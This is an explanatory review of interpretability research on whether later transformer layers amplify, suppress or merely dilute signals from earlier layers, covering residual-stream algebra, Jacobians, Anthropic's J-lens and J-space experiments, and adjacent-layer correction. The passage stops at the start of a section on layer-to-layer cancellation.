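# Whether later transformer layers amplify or suppress strong signals from earlier layers

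## How signals pass between layers, and what it means to amplify one

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. These models take in text and output a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. In between, the text passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes something from what the layers below it have produced and adds the result. An early layer might detect that a sentence is in French, and later layers can then use that information. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field's findings so far.

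Researchers have not settled whether later layers strengthen a strong signal from an earlier layer, counteract it, or leave it unchanged while the signals around it grow. They have published evidence for each. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "amplify", which can mean at least three different things in a transformer.

### The path from token to prediction

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding, in a table. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that several of the relevant experiments use, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. At each token position, the model then keeps a running vector, which is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer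 Circuits*.

A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. Each head scores the current position against itself and every earlier position, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds to the current stream a weighted mixture of vectors computed from the streams at those positions. In "The capital of France is", a head at "is" might put most of its weight on "France" and so add information about the country to the stream at "is". The MLP works at one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a sum over many neurons. Each neuron measures how far the stream points along a fixed input direction, applies a non-linear function to that number, and adds a fixed output direction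 scaled by the result.

The whole update is then

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l$$

where $x_l$ is the stream going into layer $l$. Attention works from $x_l$, and the MLP works from $x_l$ plus what attention has just added. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, call the sum of the two added vectors the layer's contribution. The same word serves for what a single head or a single MLP adds.

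Because the right-hand side includes $x_l$ itself, a signal passes up the stack unchanged unless a later layer adds a vector that changes it. A layer can remove a signal only by adding its negative, and amplify it only by adding more of it.

Amplification and suppression are both easy to build out of neurons. A neuron adds to the signal it detects if its output direction matches its input direction, and cancels the signal if the two directions are opposite. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancelling in trained models. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point strongly against their input weights, and some attention heads that mostly attend to their own position have weights that would write back the negative of what is there. They suggest that these neurons and heads may manage memory by clearing room in the residual stream. Room is scarce because, at layer 25 of a 50-layer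 model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to one. They add that the deletion might happen only under certain conditions.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too. Ferrando and colleagues split it into one term per attention head, one per MLP and one for the embedding. (Their formula leaves out the final normalisation, which rescales all the terms together.)

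### What normalisation does to a signal

Neither attention nor the MLP takes in the stream as it stands. Modern models normalise it before each of the two, an arrangement known as pre-normalisation. The usual version today is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{\sqrt{D}}{\lVert x \rVert}\, x$$

Here $D$ is the number of dimensions and $\lVert x \rVert$ is the stream's norm, or length. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean first, and both normally have learned weights for each coordinate. Without those weights, the result always has the same length. Doubling the entire stream leaves the sublayer's input unchanged, so a signal's size in that input depends on its size relative to the stream.

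*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) derives that RMSNorm divides a small change in the stream by the stream's root-mean-square size and removes any part of the change that points along the stream itself. The bare $x_l$ term still carries that part upward, but the sublayer behind the normalisation can't respond to it.

Normalisation affects strong signals in two ways. First, if the stream grows with depth, an earlier signal makes up a smaller share of the input to each new sublayer, even though no layer has suppressed it. Second, once a signal makes up most of the stream, increasing it further has less and less effect on the normalised vector. Suppose a signal is at right angles to the rest of the stream, which has length 100. A signal of length 10 accounts for about 0.10 of the normalised vector's length, one of length 100 for 0.71, and one of length 1,000 for 0.995. The last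 tenfold increase raises that fraction by only about 40 percent. So an experimenter who amplifies a signal and sees the response level off has to rule out normalisation as the cause before concluding that a later layer is suppressing the signal.

### Whether any of this is feedback

Within one forward pass, signals move only from earlier layers to later ones. Layer 20 can act on what layer 5 added, but layer 5 has finished by the time layer 20 runs. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) points out that later blocks can refine a shallow state but cannot revise it at its source. Attention to earlier tokens doesn't remove this limit. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, describe the stored states of earlier tokens as frozen in depth, meaning that only the layers above a state can use it. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) likewise says that standard attention never gives shallower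 sublayers access to the preceding token's deeper computation.

When the model generates text, the top layer's output does feed back into the bottom layer. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) traces the route from the top-layer state to the probabilities, then to the chosen token, then to the next position's embedding. The route is narrow because one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the top-layer state is a vector of thousands of numbers. The same paper cites an experiment by Biran and colleagues on questions that need two steps of recall. Models sometimes completed the first step in too late a layer for the remaining layers to do the second. Manually copying the late state back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66 percent of those failures.

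A transformer can fairly be called "autoreferential" in the limited sense that its later layers act on what the model itself produced earlier, either in lower layers during the same pass or in the text so far.

Two designs from 2026 add top-down links. *Turbo Connection* (Tang and Lu, 2026) feeds higher-layer states at one token into lower layers at the next, which raised accuracy on reasoning tasks by 0.9 to more than 10 percentage points. Qwen-3-1.7B's accuracy at judging whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones rose from 53.78 to 100 percent. Wang and colleagues feed the top-layer state back in together with the chosen token. Their one-billion-parameter models match or approach standard ones trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens, but the extra passes raised training compute by 28 to 50 percent in their largest runs.

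### Three measures of strength

A model can encode a piece of information, such as the fact that the text is in French, along a direction in the stream's space. There are three sensible ways to measure this signal's strength. Its absolute size is the length of the stream's component along the direction. Its share of the stream is that length divided by the norm of the whole stream. Its effect on the output is how much the logits change when the signal changes or disappears.

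A signal's size can grow while its share of the stream shrinks. Suppose a signal has size 10 in a stream of norm 100, and some layers later it has size 12 in a stream of norm 150. Its size has risen by 20 percent, but its share has fallen by 20 percent, from 10 percent to 8 percent. It is therefore correct to report amplification based on size or suppression based on share. If the lengths are squared, as they are for variance, the share falls by 36 percent, from 1 percent to 0.64 percent. Readers need to know what the strength was divided by to interpret a claim about amplification.

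The signal's effect on the output can follow either measure or neither. If the signal acts on the logits only directly, through the final normalisation and the unembedding, its effect follows the share. In 4,096 dimensions, RMSNorm multiplies a vector by 64 divided by its norm, so the signal in the example enters the unembedding at 6.4 in the earlier case and 5.12 in the later one. Even a small signal can have a large effect if it pushes a later neuron past its threshold or causes an attention head to attend to its position. A large signal has no effect if it is orthogonal to every direction that later weights pick up.

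Anthropic reports that the size of a signal inside its Claude models doesn't always match its effect. Its example is the J-space, a set of patterns tied to words the model is disposed to say, now or later. These patterns are smaller in magnitude than other representations, but they causally mediate performance on certain tasks. When the J-space was blocked, Claude still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

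### A layer as a matrix

There is a more exact way to say what one layer does to one signal, which is to nudge the stream slightly and look at what comes out. Write $d$ for a small change in $x_l$. The bare $x_l$ term passes $d$ through untouched. Meanwhile the layer's contribution changes by approximately $Jd$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the contribution, a table of how fast each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. So

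$$d \;\longrightarrow\; d + Jd$$

The simplest case is a $d$ that is an eigenvector of $J$, which means $J$ only rescales it, so $Jd = \lambda d$ for some number $\lambda$, the eigenvalue. The change leaves the layer as $(1+\lambda)d$. An eigenvalue of −1 erases the change, −0.3 shrinks it by 30 percent, 0 leaves it alone, and +0.5 strengthens it by half. An eigenvalue of −2 reverses its sign but keeps its size. Small effects compound over depth. A direction that has an eigenvalue of −0.1 at ten layers in a row keeps about 35 percent of its size, while one that has +0.1 grows to about 2.6 times its size. Gain is the general term for how much a later component's output changes per unit of change in an earlier signal.

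Papers define $J$ differently, which is easy to miss when comparing their results. Jaca and colleagues keep the pass-through term separate, as above. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, include it, so their eigenvalues are all higher by one, and a value of 1 means the layer leaves the signal unchanged.

Unlike in the eigenvector case, real layers also rotate signals. Fernando and Guitchounts computed exact Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples each, and about 98 percent of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobian came in complex pairs. Each pair corresponds to a plane in which signals are rotated as well as stretched or shrunk. A signal in that plane comes out pointing in a different direction, so a measurement along the original direction can show suppression when much of the signal has only rotated.

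Eigenvalues can mislead in a further way. Suppose a layer, with the pass-through included, acts on two dimensions as

$$I + J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix turns the vector (0, 1) into (4, 0.5), which is about four times as long, even though both its eigenvalues are 0.5 and it might seem to shrink every vector by half. Matrices that behave like this are called non-normal. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the part of the Jacobian due to the layer's own computation was non-normal at every layer.

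For this reason, many studies instead report the spectral norm, which is the size of the largest output change that an input change of length one can produce. How this norm changes with depth varies between models, so a finding about late-layer gain in one model family may well not hold in another. *No Free Swap* (2026) finds that it falls in GPT-2 Medium, from 1.82 at layer 1 to 0.75 at layer 20, but rises in Pythia-410M, from about 1.0 at layer 12 to about 12.3 at layer 23.

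A linear approximation of a non-linear network is quite reliable for small changes. Jaca and colleagues disturbed a single token's embedding in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that, in the middle layers, the size of the disturbance varied with its initial size raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, where exact proportion would give 1. But a strong signal is not a small change. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that adding a vector at one layer does not shift the later streams by that vector, or by any simple function of it, because every later contribution also changes in non-linear ways. The Jacobian gives a layer's response to slightly more or less of a strong signal, but not what the layer would have done without it.

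A layer can also lower a signal without responding to it. If a layer adds −3 along the French direction on every input, French or not, it always lowers the signal, but its gain for the signal is zero. A counterweight, meaning a component that opposes a signal in proportion to that signal, would have a negative gain. Distinguishing the two requires an experiment that varies the signal.

### Gating and uniform scaling

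Suppose two signals of size 10 and 5 sit in a stream of norm 100, and the stream's norm grows to 150 while both signals stay the same size. Their shares fall from 10 and 5 percent to 6.7 and 3.3 percent. This is uniform scaling, which reduces every signal's share by the same proportion, here one third. Now suppose the larger signal grows to 12 while the smaller shrinks to 1. This is gating, in which the later layers' effect on a signal depends on which signal it is, how strong it is, or what the context is.

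Transformers can produce all three kinds of dependence. A neuron's input direction determines which signals it responds to, and its non-linear function can make the response depend on strength. For example, a neuron that is inactive until a signal exceeds 8, and then subtracts the excess, would leave weaker signals unchanged and cap stronger ones at 8. Attention weights depend on the other tokens, so a head can strengthen a signal in one sentence and have no effect on the same signal in another. Normalisation, by contrast, divides every direction at a given position by the same number, which depends on how large the stream is (learned weights aside).

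Measuring one signal at one strength in one context can show that it grew or shrank, but a study has to compare at least two signals, two strengths or two contexts to establish gating.

### The basic tools

**Cosine similarity** measures the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A negative value between two layers' contributions means that one layer has partly undone what the other wrote. Even small values can be far from chance, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Patrawala and colleagues calculate that the standard deviation for independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions is about 0.016, which puts −0.1 about six standard deviations from zero. They also tried a stricter baseline, in which they drew the two vectors independently from the layers'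 real outputs. Under that baseline, a typical case of opposition came out at roughly three standard deviations.

**Ablation** means removing a component's contribution, or replacing it with an uninformative value such as its average, and recording how the output changes. It is the most direct test of whether a component matters, but later components take the altered stream as input and may change what they add. When this partly restores the output, researchers call it self-repair.

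**Patching** replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input. For example, a researcher can run a model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", then copy the residual stream at one layer and position from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the copied vector carried the information that determined the answer. Because both values come from ordinary runs, patching usually disturbs a model less than deletion does. Varying the size of the change, for example by moving only part of the way from one value to the other, also gives an estimate of gain.

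The **logit lens** applies the model's unembedding to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a ranking of next tokens at each depth, which shows how a prediction rises or falls from layer to layer. The method assumes that middle layers encode tokens the way the last layer does, which the architecture does not guarantee.

A **sparse autoencoder**, or SAE, is a small separate network trained to break a vector into a few recognisable parts. It writes a contribution $c$ as

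$$c = e + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i v_i$$

where each $v_i$ is a feature direction from a large learned dictionary, $\beta_i$ is how active that feature is, $k$ is usually below 500, and $e$ is the error left over. Researchers then label the features by looking at the texts that activate them. For questions about amplification the attraction is obvious, since an SAE turns "the signal" from a vague notion into a direction with a number attached. The number describes one layer's vector, however, and leaves open what later layers do with it.

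### Where the views part

On one view, later layers amplify selected signals, giving a small part of the early layers' output a disproportionate influence on what the model does next. The leading candidates for these signals are the word-linked patterns that Anthropic describes in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On another view, later layers suppress earlier signals. Patrawala and colleagues hold that each layer partly reverses the one directly before it, and other researchers have found components near the end of the model that suppress whichever prediction is strongest. On a third view, the early layers' output becomes a smaller part of the residual stream because the stream grows as later layers add to it, without any mechanism that targets particular signals.

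These can all be true of one model at once. The signal that went from 10 in 100 to 12 in 150 grew in size but shrank as a share of the total. The views conflict on narrower questions. One is whether later layers oppose earlier ones in an intact model, or whether the opposition is partly a product of ablation, which changes the input to every later component. Another is whether a signal's strength affects how later layers treat it. The pushing-back view might suggest that strong signals meet the most resistance, the amplifying view that they prevail, and simple fading that strength makes no difference. The last is how to measure suppression, since a negative cosine, a negative eigenvalue and a drop in share can each be taken for it, and any one can occur without the other two.

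## The case that later layers amplify selected signals

Most of the evidence that later layers amplify selected signals comes from one group at Anthropic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They found that later layers respond far more strongly to a particular set of directions, one for each token in the vocabulary, than to most others.

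### How the J-lens finds a direction for each token

Suppose a researcher makes a small change to the residual stream at one layer and one position. This changes the final-layer stream at the same position and, through attention, at later positions. A Jacobian again describes each of these effects to a first approximation, but this one covers all the remaining layers at once and includes the pass-through term.

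On any one text, the Jacobian depends on what the model is doing with the signal there. If the text asks for the capital of France, a stronger "France" signal mainly makes "Paris" more likely. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the model's general disposition to say "France", so they averaged the Jacobian over a thousand texts of 128 tokens each. Within each text they also averaged over the position of the nudge, $t$, and over the position of its effect, $t'$, which can be the same position or any later one:

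$$\bar{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Multiplying $\bar{J}_\ell$ by the unembedding matrix gives a table in which each row is one token's J-lens vector. Among small pushes of a given length, a push along the "France" vector raises the score of "France" the most on average, now or later in the text. The logit lens is the special case in which $\bar{J}_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged.

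For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears near the top of the J-lens ranking in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the stream with an "ant" component, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind on Sonnet 4.5, the answer that fit the new concept became the model's first choice in 70 percent of trials.

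The rankings are mostly noise in the first third of the model, become meaningful at about L38, and show little except the next token after about L92. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and relabelled them from 0 to 100, so L38 is 38% of the way through the model. Several statistics change at around the same depths. From L38, for example, the scores concentrate on a few tokens, and the same word tends to rank first from one position to the next. Gurnee and colleagues leave open the possibility that the early layers also hold signals of this kind, in a form that the averaged Jacobian misses.

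### Small signals with large effects

In the middle band, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at a position, and together they explain less than 10 percent of the stream's variance. The J-space is the set of vectors that a small number of J-lens vectors can add up to, so each concept the model represents has a part inside the J-space and a remainder outside it.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they tried to replace its choice with another item, using either the J-space part of each concept's vector or only the remainder. The J-space part held just 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance, but they rescaled both changes to the same length. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials with the J-space part and 5 percent with the remainder. When they also stopped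 the remainder from changing the J-space in later layers, the new item never reached the top five.

The pushes were equally long, so their size can't explain the difference. Measured by effect on the output, the later layers amplified one push and barely responded to the other. This result is less surprising given that the test required the model to name something, and the J-lens selects directions that lead the model to name things.

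In a second test, the model had to answer with something other than the concept itself. The researchers used 90 two-step questions like the one about the spider. This time they estimated the vector for the unspoken middle step without the J-lens, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder as before. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, the rate fell from 28 to 6 percent, so most of the remainder's effect had also passed through the J-space.

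The same signal can also affect a model's output in one task but not in another. In eight short prose passages, the researchers replaced the signal for the passage's language with the signal for another language. When they replaced Spanish with French, the model's answer to which language the passage was in changed to "French", and its answer to a request for a famous author in that language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the output was still fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens rankings about equally often in all these tasks, so the signal's presence didn't determine its effect. This is gating by context. General growth of the residual stream can't easily explain it, because that would weaken the signal equally in every task.

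Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, suggests why training might produce such signals. His argument appears in his part of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited. When a model processes the name "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" before anything in the text calls for them. Many later computations might need "basketball", and many earlier ones might produce it. Using the same direction for all of them is efficient, much as separate parts of a computer program share an interface. If only one later circuit uses a concept, a shared direction is unnecessary, and the model could store the concept in some other way.

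### How strongly the next MLP responds

To measure amplification more directly, Gurnee and colleagues fed a vector of length one along a chosen direction to the MLP in the next layer and measured the length of the output. They divided this by the median length for random directions, so a value of 1 means that the output is as long as it would be for a typical random direction. They call this ratio "MLP gain". The term is looser here than in the earlier definition, because the ratio compares output lengths for one fixed input without varying the signal.

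For J-lens vectors, the ratio is close to 1 in the early layers, rises to roughly 10 in the middle layers and falls again near the end. For comparison, the ratio stays near 1 at every depth for the output directions of neurons in the preceding layer's MLP, which are directions the model itself writes along. So the MLPs don't respond strongly to a direction just because the previous layer writes along it.

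They also tested features from sparse autoencoders, sorted by how closely each feature matched a small number of J-lens vectors. The best-matching 1 percent had the highest gain, while the bottom half had gain close to that of random directions. In the early part of the middle band, the top features had higher gain than the J-lens vectors. The researchers suggest that these features may lie closer to the directions the model uses, since a J-lens vector has to correspond to a single token.

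The weights of individual neurons fit this pattern. The researchers compared each neuron's weights with equal numbers of J-lens vectors and neuron directions from adjacent layers, and recorded which vector matched best. The best match was a J-lens vector for about 15 percent of neurons before the middle band and 60 to 65 percent within it. In a related comparison with autoencoder features, the preference for J-lens vectors was strongest among input weights early in the band and among output weights late in it.

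A tenfold response is not the same as a tenfold stronger signal. The measurement records the length of the MLP's output and ignores its direction. Given a "France" signal, an MLP could add more "France", add "Paris", or add the negative of "France". More "France" would amplify the signal itself, "Paris" would amplify only its influence, and the negative would suppress it, yet each could give a ratio of 10. (Strengthening in the literal sense does appear in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, which the section on fading signals discusses.)

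One of the Anthropic experiments shows a J-space signal helping to keep its own word out of the output. The researchers wrote sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They then asked the model to name either the country or a country that the sentence was *not* about. Removing the "France" vector between L38 and L54 barely affected the model's ability to name France. But when the task was to avoid France, the removal made the model name it about five times as often, across 63 such items. Removing a different concept from the same category had a much smaller effect. The model therefore needed the early "France" signal to suppress "France" later. So a component with a large gain on a signal may be opposing that signal.

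Fernando and Guitchounts found non-normal layers, which would allow certain signals to grow along the residual stream even where the eigenvalues suggest that they shrink. But this result doesn't establish that the directions that grow are the ones tied to words.

### How much of the gain comes from the method

The J-lens picks out directions by their downstream effects, so it would be odd if later components did not respond to them. The algebra makes this more precise. Any matrix stretches some input directions more than others, and $\bar{J}_\ell$ can be written as

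$$\bar{J}_\ell = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

where the $v_i$ are input directions at right angles to each other, the $u_i$ are the corresponding output directions, and $\sigma_i$ is the factor by which the matrix stretches $v_i$. If a token has the unembedding vector $w$, its J-lens vector is $\sum_i \sigma_i (w \cdot u_i)\, v_i$. Each input direction enters in proportion to its stretch. J-lens vectors therefore lean towards the directions that the remaining layers stretch most, and the next MLP is responsible for part of that stretching.

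The comparison with neuron output directions doesn't answer this objection, because nobody chose those directions for their effects. The comparison with autoencoder features answers it somewhat better, because an autoencoder learns its features without using any Jacobian. The researchers do use the J-lens to sort the features, and the gain rises with the score they sort by, which measures how sharply a feature singles out a few tokens. But doubling all of a feature's token scores would leave that sorting score unchanged, so the sorting doesn't directly favour features with large effects.

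The gain of J-lens vectors is also near 1 in the early layers, even though the researchers constructed those vectors in the same way. If the construction alone produced the tenfold response, some of it should presumably appear there too. But the early J-lens vectors are crowded into a small part of the space and may not capture anything the model uses, which weakens this argument. A sharper control would be directions that have equally large downstream effects but don't single out any token. The gain test included no such group, so it remains unclear how much of the tenfold response is due to the link with words.

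Another problem is that the test feeds the MLP one direction alone. Gurnee and colleagues concede that the gain may depend on what else is in the stream, and they offer the measure as a first approximation. In a normal run, if 25 J-lens vectors at right angles to each other shared 10 percent of the variance equally, each would account for 0.4 percent of the total variance and have about 6 percent of the stream's length. In the test, one vector is the entire input. Because neurons are non-linear, the MLP's response to that vector alone may be a poor guide to its response when the signal is a sixteenth as large and mixed with many others. The swap experiments are better evidence on this point because they leave the rest of the stream in place.

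### Attention heads that relay the signals

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for attention heads that specialise in carrying J-lens vectors from one position to another. They used each head's weights to calculate what it would write if it attended to a position containing a given vector. They scored how long this output was relative to the outputs for random vectors, and whether it pointed more towards the original vector than towards the others in the set. A head had to do well on both scores to qualify.

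The second score tests whether a head preserves the signal it carries, which the MLP test does not. A head that turned "France" into "Paris", or into the negative of "France", would fail it, so the selected heads do copy their signals. As a control, the researchers randomly rotated all the J-lens vectors together, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them. The best heads for the rotated set scored much lower on both measures, so the selected heads must be attuned to the J-lens directions in particular, and not just to any set with the same geometry.

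The researchers next set the output of the top 1 percent of heads in the middle band to zero. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of random heads in the same layers. On ordinary documents, 67 percent of the 25 highest-ranked J-lens tokens stayed in the top 25 at the worst-affected layers, compared with 86 percent for the random heads. The model's preferred next token changed at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for the random heads.

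Some loss of J-lens content was expected because of how the researchers chose the heads. They used only the model's weights to choose them, so a change in behaviour is more informative. In one experiment, they told Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, added the J-lens vector for a concept such as "lightning" throughout the user's message, and asked what Claude noticed. Claude reported the planted concept in 54 percent of trials. Turning off the relay heads reduced the rate to 9 percent, while turning off random heads raised it slightly. The planted signal had little effect on Claude's words until the point in the answer where Claude named what it had detected, so the heads seem to make the signal available for later use without forcing it into the output.

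This is amplification in the sense that the signal spreads to more places, even if it doesn't grow at its original position. The measurements come from ablation, so self-repair may have hidden part of what the heads do in an undisturbed model.

### When two signals compete

The experiments described so far compare signals of different kinds. Testing whether later layers favor stronger signals over weaker ones requires varying only the signal's strength. Gurnee and colleagues did something close to this with artificial mixtures of country names.

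They took 40 ordinary sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and 16 pairs of countries whose names are single tokens. In place of a country's embedding they inserted a weighted average of two,

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\, e_A$$

and moved $\alpha$ from 0, which is purely country B, to 1, which is purely country A. At every layer they recorded the stream at that position. They then calculated where it lay on the line between the stream for pure B and the stream for pure A, with B at 0 and A at 1. The calculation doesn't involve the J-lens, so the worry about how the J-lens selects directions doesn't arise.

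In the early layers, the stream's position on the line followed the mixture fairly smoothly. From about L38 onwards, it stayed close to one end or the other and jumped between them at a threshold value of $\alpha$. The shift was gradual and happened mostly between L21 and L42. The width of the transition at each layer is the change in $\alpha$ needed to move the stream from 10 to 90 percent of the way along the line. If a layer's response simply copied the mixture, the width would be 0.8. With a width of 0.2, the response would be four times as steep on average over that stretch and almost flat elsewhere. The measured width shrank steeply with depth. It shrank somewhat earlier, and to a somewhat lower value, for the part of the stream along the two countries' J-lens vectors.

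They also looked at the most ambiguous mixture for each pair, where the average response was about midway between the two countries. That average could mean that every response was near the middle, or that about half were near each country. In the early layers, the responses clustered around the middle. By about halfway up the model, responses in the J-space part of the stream had split into two groups, one near each country. Much of the rest of the stream had not yet split at that depth, but it had by the middle of the band.

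This experiment comes closest to testing whether later layers favour the stronger signal, because the sentence and the pair of countries stay the same and only the balance between the two signals changes. Normalisation alone can't produce the result, since dividing the whole stream by one number doesn't alter that balance. The later layers must be treating the two signals differently depending on which is stronger. Amplification and suppression are hard to tell apart here, though. When the mixture is 80 percent A, for example, the stream ends up looking almost like pure A, so A's share has risen and B's has fallen.

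The measurement leaves open how this happens, and in particular whether any layer removes the weaker signal. The line between pure A and pure B at a late layer includes everything the layers have added about each country. Suppose the original embeddings differ by a vector of length 1, and later layers add country-specific facts that differ by a vector of length 3 at right angles to it. If the mixture is 60 percent A and the later layers add facts only about A, the stream lies at

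$$\frac{0.6 \times 1^2 + 1 \times 3^2}{1^2 + 3^2} = 0.96$$

even though the original mixture is still there untouched. New material about the winner is enough to produce an apparently decisive result.

Strength is also not the only thing that determines which signal wins. When the researchers fixed the mixture for a pair of countries at its most ambiguous value, some sentences shifted the result toward one country and some toward the other. A model's calculation on a fixed input gives the same result each time, apart from small numerical differences, so the remaining variation must have come from the sentences. The words before the country's name can therefore decide a near-tie, and the signal with slightly more weight may lose.

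Blended embeddings are also unnatural inputs, since no text gives the model a token that is half one country and half another. The early layers have learned to recognise a limited number of embeddings, so they may correct a blend to the nearest one as if it were an error. They wouldn't necessarily do the same with two well-formed signals from different parts of a real sentence. The sharp boundaries don't seem to be specific to one Claude model, though. Gurnee and colleagues note that Janiak and colleagues had already found stable regions with sharp borders in the middle layers when they moved gradually between inputs.

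Competition between more natural signals seems milder. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the J-lens rankings at any one time, and only one or two at any single layer. When a list of animals gave way to a list of colours, the animals dropped out within a few words. But when the researchers told Claude to concentrate on two unrelated concepts while copying a sentence, both appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict. When they paired a concept with mental arithmetic instead, the two rarely appeared at the same token, and the answer to the sum reached the top of the rankings in 72 percent of trials, down from 95 percent. So some signals do crowd others out, but this apparently depends on what the model is doing with them as well as how many there are.

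### The demand for a test of all-or-none entry

According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain has many specialised processes that work without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared system that makes it available to all of them. Two of the theory's main developers, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, assessed Anthropic's results at the company's invitation.

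Their theory predicts that a stimulus strong enough to enter the workspace triggers what they call ignition. About a quarter of a second after the stimulus, the brain's response suddenly amplifies itself and spreads widely, while the response to a weaker stimulus dies away. A stimulus at the threshold produces the full response only some of the time. Ignition also strengthens activity in the circuits that first detected the stimulus, which a standard transformer can't do within one pass.

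Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that "Ignition remains to be fully demonstrated". They propose showing the same picture at different contrasts to a model that accepts images. If the J-space works like the brain's workspace, its signal for the picture's content should be absent at low contrast and switch on abruptly at some threshold, while signals in earlier layers should rise steadily with contrast. At the threshold, repeated runs should fall into two groups, one with the signal and one without it. They also suggest giving the model two concepts to hold at once, to see whether one interferes with the other.

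Dehaene and Naccache wrote this before the Anthropic researchers added the country mixtures and the mental arithmetic test. In a later note, they accept that the J-space moves quickly to an all-or-none representation of one of the two possibilities. They also read the moderate loss of performance on the double task as a sign of limited capacity, though they are unsure whether the limits resemble those in humans.

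The country experiment still differs from the one they asked for. As $\alpha$ rises, one country's signal gets stronger and the other's gets weaker, so at least one is always fairly strong, and the experiment tests which of the two prevails. The contrast experiment would test whether a single signal has to reach a certain strength before later layers amplify it at all, which is closer to the question of how those layers treat strong signals. A text-only version might fade one country's embedding in from an uninformative average and follow its J-lens score through the layers. Gurnee and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the competition they observe matches ignition in the brain.

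### Results on other models

Outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights, so independent checks have to use open models. Nanda's team used Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B to replicate what he regards as the core claims, which are that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory and that the J-lens is a useful way to read it. He found the evidence for this working memory overwhelming.

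Nanda is less sure about the finer properties of the J-space, including those in the section on the MLP gain, the relay heads and the country mixtures. He finds the evidence for them largely plausible, but suspects that some of it may have other explanations or may not carry over to other models. His caution comes partly from his own work on Qwen. In Claude, the best layers for swapping the unspoken middle step of a two-step question come before the best layers for swapping the answer, which suggests that the model computes the answer from the middle step. On some of the Qwen prompts he examined, the two swaps were about equally effective, which would also happen if "France" and "Paris" merely shared a general French component.

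The J-lens is easy to try on other models. Gurnee and colleagues released their code and report that the J-lens beat older lenses with as few as 10 texts. Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small reproduction on an open model. Successful J-lens readings on more models would support the existence of word-linked signals, but testing whether later layers amplify them would also require repeating the gain, relay and mixture experiments.

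## The case that each layer partly cancels the one before it

The Anthropic experiments follow directions that the researchers chose because of their effects on later layers. Patrawala and colleagues instead took everything that one layer adds to the residual stream and measured whether the next layer adds something in the same direction or the opposite one. In most of the models they tried, the next layer's addition points partly in the opposite direction. They named this the Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism, though adjacent-layer correction is a plainer name.

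### How strongly adjacent layers oppose each other

Many interpretability researchers assume that layers build on one another. For example, when a model reads "France", each successive layer would add facts about France to the residual stream. If so, the cosine similarity between two layers' contributions should rarely be negative.

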